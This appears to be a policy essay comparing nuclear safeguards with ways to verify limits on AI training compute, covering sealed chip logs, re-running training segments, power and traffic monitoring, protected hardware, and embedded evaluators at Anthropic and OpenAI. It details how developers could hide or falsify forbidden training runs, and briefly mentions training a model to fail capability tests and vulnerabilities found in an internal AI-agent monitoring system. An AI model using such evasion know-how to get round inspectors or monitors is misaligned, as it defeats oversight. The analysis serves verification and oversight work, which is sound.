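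AI secrets are much easier to steal and use than centrifuge secrets once an inspector, or an inspector's instrument, can read what is stored on the computers. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which can be copied over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over 13 minutes. The copy is perfect, and the thief needs only enough chips to use it, not a factory, whereas Pakistan still had to learn to build the centrifuges after Khan's theft.

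Nobody can memorize a model's weights, but an engineer who reads the right page of code may remember a training method that saves a competitor months of experiments. The best protection for a centrifuge design is that centrifuges are hard to make. Training methods have little such protection, because the competitor already has the chips and staff to use them.

Keeping visits short is therefore a poor safeguard for AI secrets. The risk depends on whether inspectors can read the developer's files or connect anything to its systems. Spies could also exploit monitoring devices, and Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet them thoroughly. Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to chips, and they accept the risk of leaks as a drawback of their proposal. Others may judge that risk differently, especially if they think a stolen model would be dangerous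 in itself. The premise holds if inspectors only look around, but it fails if they can read files, and the checks that would reveal most about compliance require some reading by a person or a machine.

### What a developer could do with two hours' notice

The two-hour rule for cascade halls works because staff can cover a secret in that time but cannot rebuild pipework. In a data centre, two hours would also be enough to hide a violation. An operator can stop a forbidden training run in seconds, save its state, move or encrypt the files, and start a permitted computation in its place. When the inspectors leave, the forbidden run can continue from where it stopped.

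Stopping a training run for inspections would delay it very little. At twelve surprise visits a year, the most the Hexapartite participants expected, about three would fall within a 90-day run. If each visit stopped the run for six hours, the developer would lose 18 hours, less than 1% of the run.

Shorter notice would not solve this, because even an inspector who arrived unannounced would need more than a few seconds to get from the gate to the machines. Surprise visits would still help inspectors count chips, which are heavy, expensive and wired in place. To find out what the chips had been used for, inspectors would need a record that the developer could not change after the visit was announced. Boyer and colleagues proposed the mailbox and cameras for a milder version of this problem, involving cylinders at enrichment plants. At a data centre, inspectors would have to rely mostly on the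 record. But it might also reveal how the developer trains its models, so it would need protection too.

### How much cheating would go unnoticed

Governments have not agreed on an AI equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantities and deadlines, so nobody can yet say whether a given chance of detection is high enough.

In one respect, inspectors would have more time with AI than with enrichment. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI work as using thousands of high-end chips for several months, while the operator of a large enrichment plant might make its first significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium within days. But once a model exists, its owner can misuse it immediately, with far fewer chips than it took to train. Baker and colleagues leave small-scale use mostly outside their scheme and concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even in such use.

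The nuclear record is somewhat encouraging. Baker found no known case in which a state had tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards. But he also found that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria had built secret facilities that went undetected under the older safeguards agreements. An AI developer or government might likewise hide a data centre, and Baker knew of no equivalent to the uranium particles that can reveal an enrichment plant.

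Baker and colleagues hope to make up for such gaps by combining methods. If six independent methods each had a 30% chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it 88% of the time. That figure is an illustration, and it would be too high if one trick, such as a false design for a chip they all relied on, could defeat several methods at once. A cheater would also look for the task that inspectors perform worst, so excellent monitoring of declared data centres would not help much if a hidden one were easy to build.

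The tolerable risk depends on the rule's purpose. An agreement that only required developers to report large training runs could still work if it occasionally missed one. Scher and colleagues fear human extinction and can tolerate very little risk, so they would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many university laboratories and small firms. Enrichment safeguards never had to cover so many people, because very few have a lawful use for a uranium centrifuge.

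### Whether rivals would accept a common rule

There are few frontier AI developers, just as there were few holders of centrifuge technology. Belfield expected international rules to concern only five to ten of the largest companies. As with Urenco, a common rule could appeal to them because none would be the only one to admit inspectors.

The six governments in the Hexapartite talks were friendly with one another, and the Soviet Union did not take part. An AI agreement would have to include both the United States and China to cover all the leading developers, and those two governments are much further apart. American agencies are publicly accusing Chinese companies of copying American models. Each government would have reason to suspect that the other's inspectors were coming to take its technology.

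Rivals have accepted inspections before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which Scher and colleagues cite, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites. However, those inspectors mostly counted and measured missiles, and no company's commercial future depended on what they saw. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes a less encouraging case, in which the United States rejected a method of verifying the ban on biological weapons because it might expose proprietary information. It also notes that Russia stopped American inspections under New START in August 2022, during the war in Ukraine.

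The incentive to join also differs. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons accepted inspections partly in return for access to civil nuclear technology, a bargain that *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses as a possible model for AI. Belfield proposes offering advanced chips in return for inspections. That might attract countries that cannot make them, but it gives the United States, which leads in designing them, little reason to open its own data centres to inspectors.

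Of the five premises, this one is the furthest from being met between the leading powers and the one that events could change fastest. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. The will to search for secret nuclear plants was also missing until the discovery of Iraq's weapons programme in 1991.

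## How an AI developer's secrets could be protected during inspection

Governments that wanted a common rule would still have to agree on what inspectors could see when checking it. Suppose a developer has declared a data centre with 10,000 AI chips. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the developer achieves 40% of that. An agreement forbids any training run above 10²⁵ operations, ten times the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose. The developer says that in the past year it trained one large model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and used the rest of its computing for small experiments and answering customers' questions.

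### What a chip count shows

At 40% utilization the site performs about 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day, so it could reach the limit in 29 days. Over a year it could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶, enough for a dozen runs at the limit or one run at twelve times the limit. Inspectors can learn from a chip count that a violation was possible, but not whether one took place. A count would be much more useful at a site with 300 chips, which would need more than two and a half years to reach the limit.

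A developer gives away little by disclosing how many chips it has. A competitor who learns the number can estimate the company's computing budget, but developers often announce such figures themselves.

### Sealed logs and surprise visits

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to keep the unalterable record that inspectors need. Each chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, would occasionally copy whatever model weights are in the chip's memory. It would do this at random moments so that the developer couldn't load harmless weights just beforehand. The developer would keep the copy, and the chip would store only a hash, a short cryptographic fingerprint of the copy. Nobody could work out the weights from the fingerprint, but changing even one weight would produce a different fingerprint. The developer would later have to produce training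 records that account for each fingerprint.

An inspector who reads such a log learns nothing about the model. Belfield describes anonymized usage reports that also protect the developer. An auditor sends challenges to random chips and learns from a late reply only that the chip may be busy. These reports would not help much here, because the developer admits that its chips are busy.

Logging can slow training. In Shavit's example, each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so with 10,000 chips, one would save a snapshot about every 86 seconds. Chips in a training run have to wait for each other, so if a run used all 10,000 chips and each snapshot paused it for one second, the run would lose about 1% of its time.

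The fingerprints stay on the chip, so inspectors who visit unannounced do not have to catch a forbidden run in progress. They can arrive with a random list of serial numbers and leave the other racks covered. For each chip on the list, they check that the serial number matches, read the fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. A developer that doesn't want inspectors in the building could remove the server's storage and send the rest of the server to a neutral site.

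The inspectors' chance of finding evidence can be calculated with the formula for random visits to an enrichment plant, using the share of chips that hold evidence instead of the share of days on which a visit would succeed. A cheating developer would keep the share of chips as small as possible. By Shavit's method, performing 10²⁵ forbidden operations over a year takes at least 317 chips at full speed, or 3.2% of the chips at this site. Some of those chips will not have saved a snapshot in time, so only about 3% of the site's chips would hold evidence. Inspectors would then need 76 chip inspections a year for a 90% chance of detection.

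This calculation covers only runs of at least twice the limit, because a run is still legal when it produces snapshots during its first 10²⁵ operations. To catch smaller excesses, inspectors could apply the method to half the limit, which would take about twice as many inspections. Shavit estimated that catching runs of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in a world with 10 million chips would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

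The estimate depends on every chip keeping a log, but many older chips lack the necessary security features. Shavit also knew of no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt at first. Inspectors could then vouch only for the chips that the developer let them monitor.

### Reading the records on site

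A fingerprint shows that something ran on a chip, but not what it was. Inspectors could look this up in the developer's training records, in a room at the data centre, much as the IAEA may examine sensitive design documents on a state's own premises. For a typical language model they could check the declared total with a common rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of weights the model uses to process each token, and D the number of tokens in training. A model with 250 billion weights, trained on 6 trillion tokens, takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, the number the developer declared.

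The check takes a minute, but it reveals N and D to the inspector, and a competitor would want these values and anyone could remember them. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture even from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has more access at Anthropic than any other outside evaluator, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

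Developers have shown outsiders other sensitive documents. In 2025, when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, the company gave METR the unredacted report, an unredacted draft of an internal review, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR tried to indicate which of its conclusions relied on this evidence, so that readers would know what they had to take on trust.

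Records can also be false. A developer could record only half the tokens it used to train a model. Or it could train one model with 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations and declare two runs of 8 × 10²⁴ each. To rule this out, inspectors have to check that the recorded computation took place.

### Re-running random segments

Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the original. Shavit therefore suggested repeating small parts of it, building on a technique called proof-of-learning that computer scientists had published in 2021. In a version suited to a secretive developer, the check would work as follows:

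1. During training, the developer divides the run into short segments. For each one it saves a checkpoint, which contains the weights and everything else the software needs to resume from that point, and a list of the data used.
2. The developer calculates a fingerprint of each segment's records, combines these into a single fingerprint and publishes it. After that it cannot change any record without the change showing.
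3. Only then does a random draw select the segments to check.
4. Trusted machines inside the site load the selected records, compare them with the published fingerprint and repeat the training steps.
5. The machines report whether the result matches the next checkpoint, and release nothing else.

The order of these steps matters because a developer that knew the selection in advance could falsify everything outside it. Inspectors should also check the first segment every time, to see whether the run began with random weights. If a developer had split one large run into two, the second would have started from a model that was already trained.

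If 1% of a run's segments were false, inspectors who checked 100 at random would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one false segment (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and checking 300 would raise that to about 95%. These figures are illustrative and do not come from any of the papers. The number of checks needed depends heavily on how much the developer has to falsify. For a 95% chance of detection, inspectors would need 14 checks if a fifth of the run were false, and about 3,000 if one segment in a thousand were.

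The checking time and storage needed depend on how finely the developer divides the run. With 10,000 segments, 300 checks repeat 3% of the work, which would take 78 days on a trusted cluster of 100 chips, each as fast as one of the developer's. With 100,000 segments, the checks would take 8 days, but the developer would have to store ten times as many checkpoints. At 12 bytes per weight, each checkpoint of the example model takes up 3 terabytes, so 100,000 of them would fill 300,000 terabytes.

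*SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, offers a way to reduce the storage. After each epoch, or pass through the training data, the scientist publishes a combined fingerprint. A random number generated only after that, such as one derived from the next entry in a public ledger, determines which segments the scientist keeps. The scientist deletes the rest, so the disk never holds more than one epoch of checkpoints plus earlier selections. Developers often train large language models on most of their data only once, so they would have to select segments more than once an epoch.

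Two honest runs of the same segment may also differ slightly, because chips do not always round and add numbers in the same order. *SciCheck* therefore measures how far the repeated result is from the recorded one, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. The inspectorate has to choose a tolerance strict enough to catch cheating but loose enough to avoid too many false alarms. If an honest segment failed once in a thousand checks, an inspection with 300 checks would have about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. Trusted machines could repeat a failed segment before anyone made an accusation, but that would not help if the cause was a lasting difference between the two sets of chips.

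### Prototypes without the secrecy

Recent designs show how the checking could work, but they do not yet protect the developer's secrets. In *OVIG* (2026), a customer hires a provider to train a model. The provider commits to its records, a committee repeats randomly selected parts of the training, and the provider is paid only if every selected part passes. But the customer publishes the initial model, the data and the training procedure beforehand, which a frontier developer would not do. In *SciCheck*, too, another scientist with access to the data repeats the work.

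*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a simpler prototype, a platform that trains a model for an engineer and produces a signed list of everything that went into the model. A verifier can use the signatures and fingerprints to confirm that nobody has altered the list or the files, but does not repeat any training. The prototype handles two basic machine-learning tasks, classification and regression, on tables and images, which are far simpler than training a frontier language model. The signed list is also only as reliable as the platform that produced it.

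*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes repeating the training in a data centre that both sides trust, where the sensitive records would be decrypted only for the check. It rates the method's feasibility as medium and estimates that it is one to five years away. Much of the remaining work concerns the shared data centre. The developer must be sure that the machines there cannot leak its model, and the inspectorate must be sure that the developer has not rigged them to report a match.

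Nobody has shown that the check would always catch a clever developer who tried to fool it. Shavit thought it plausible that finding a second, false history for the same weights would be very difficult, but did not prove it. Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to work out how to test for code and data designed to deceive such checks.

### Work the developer never declared

Repeating segments can confirm the runs in the developer's records but cannot reveal a run that is missing from them. The chip fingerprints in Shavit's scheme would help reveal missing runs, because the developer would have to explain each fingerprint. For their compute accounting, Baker and colleagues also suggest estimating the site's total computing from its electricity use.

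*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines the limits of such estimates. A power meter cannot confirm that the declared work was done, so the paper assumes that another check, such as repeating part of the work, has confirmed it. Even then, the operator controls the chips' speed, idle states and number format, all of which affect how much computing can be done per unit of electricity. If the developer secretly found settings that saved a tenth of the electricity, it could use that electricity to perform another 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations over a year, enough to break the limit without changing the meter reading.

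More detailed measurements might distinguish one kind of work from another. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip. A related data set includes training hidden inside work that the operator declared as serving a model to users, which is what inspectors in the example would worry about. But results from one chip in a laboratory may not carry over to 10,000 chips in a noisy data centre. A detailed record of the current might also reveal something about the developer's methods, in which case the trusted machines would have to protect it too.

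Inspectors could also monitor the data traffic entering and leaving the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives a schematic design for a gateway that would record this traffic without changes to individual chips. But a secret training run might send very little through the gateway until the finished model was sent out.

### A yes/no answer from protected hardware

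Inspectors can also put their test inside a processor that neither side can look into. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that keeps code and data hidden even from the machine's owner. Many modern processors have one, as does Nvidia's H100 AI chip. An inspection could use it in five steps:

1. The inspectorate writes a test program, and the developer reads it to make sure that it will release only the agreed answer.
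2. The protected area loads the program and signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies exactly which program is running.
3. Both sides check the attestation.
4. The developer sends in its training records or its model in encrypted form. The inspectorate can add secret test questions in the same way. Only the protected area can decrypt them.
5. The program runs the test and releases a signed yes or no.

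In the example, the program would add up the operations in the training records and report only whether the total exceeds 10²⁵. It would also compare the records' fingerprint with the one the developer published earlier, so the developer could not submit different records. Inspectors would not learn N or D, the two numbers they would have seen in the reading room.

As with the yes/no measurement in a cascade hall, the secret is safe only if inspectors cannot choose the limit freely. If they could repeat the test with a new limit each time, each answer would halve the range of possible values, and ten answers would narrow it about a thousandfold. The two sides should therefore fix the limit and the number of tests in advance.

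The inspectorate may also need to keep its test questions secret. If it tests whether a model can do something dangerous, a developer that knew the questions could train the model to fail them. *Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) describes a prototype that keeps both the model and the test data confidential. The prototype ran typical benchmarks on Llama-3.1, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. The design also publishes the signed results in a public register, so that users can check whether they are talking to a model that passed.

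Some companies already run models in protected hardware. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft service that does so and publishes which versions of the model and its instructions it has approved. Testing a finished model this way is therefore fairly realistic. Checking a whole training run is much harder because the run uses thousands of chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judged the technology better suited to limited tasks on a single chip, pending Nvidia's promised support for larger groups of chips. Until that support arrives, inspectors could use protected hardware to add up the records, but they would still have to repeat random segments of the run to check whether the records were true.

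Shavit accepted that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its built-in protections, but expected most such attacks to leave damage that a later inspection would find. Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Baker and colleagues recommend openly published designs that experts from each side can examine. This would matter a great deal if Chinese inspectors had to rely on a signature from an American chip.

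### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

The arrangements developers have accepted so far rely more on contracts than on cryptography. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside the company with about the same access as an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people familiar with the talks. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. The companies also feared that evaluators would take what they learned to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and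 barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Later in October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. The employees may not see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question these redactions without revealing what they cover, so readers at least learn that the two sides disagree.

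Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was in that tier when it began reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic also chose the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess.

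### OpenAI's narrower pilot

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists a secure on-site environment, cooling-off periods and responsible disclosure periods among the protocols. Depending on what each evaluation needs, the assessors may see some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI may therefore be offering assessors more access than the owner of a centrifuge design ever offered an inspector.

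Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms for this kind of inspection. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, studying how well the company's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. They will use devices that OpenAI provides. OpenAI must approve each person and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

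OpenAI sees the report before publication and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish any results about such models. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of the company's management but part of the wider organization. The IAEA's inspectors, by contrast, report to a board of governments.

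Transluce itself says this access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the pilot did not meet the promise. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled its details.

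A short assessment can still be useful. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. In October 2026 METR reported that the two had found several new vulnerabilities.

These arrangements show that developers will let some outsiders read secrets that covers and sealed logs would hide. But the developers chose the outsiders, can negotiate the terms and could end the programme. Each company has set its own terms, much as Brazil did at Resende, so the company with stricter terms cannot cite its competitor's secrecy without admitting that it gave less access itself. None of the published tasks is to count chips or check a limit on computing. A developer that trusts METR would also not necessarily trust inspectors sent by a rival government.

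### Legal powers in Europe and California

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators do not need a developer's invitation to examine its models. The European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose AI models since August 2026. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model when the developer's documents are insufficient or when it is investigating serious risks. It may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

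Article 78 protects the developer in terms similar to those in the IAEA's safeguards agreements. Authorities must respect trade secrets and source code, request only the data they strictly need, protect it against intrusion and delete it once they no longer need it. Like the IAEA's rules, these provisions govern what officials do with a secret after they have seen it. They do not require a way for the Commission to check a model without seeing the secret, though sealed records or protected hardware could help it limit its requests to the data it needs.

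California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, relies on publication instead of inspection. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, including the extent to which they used outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets, but must describe and justify the redactions as fully as they can without revealing the secrets. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published version.
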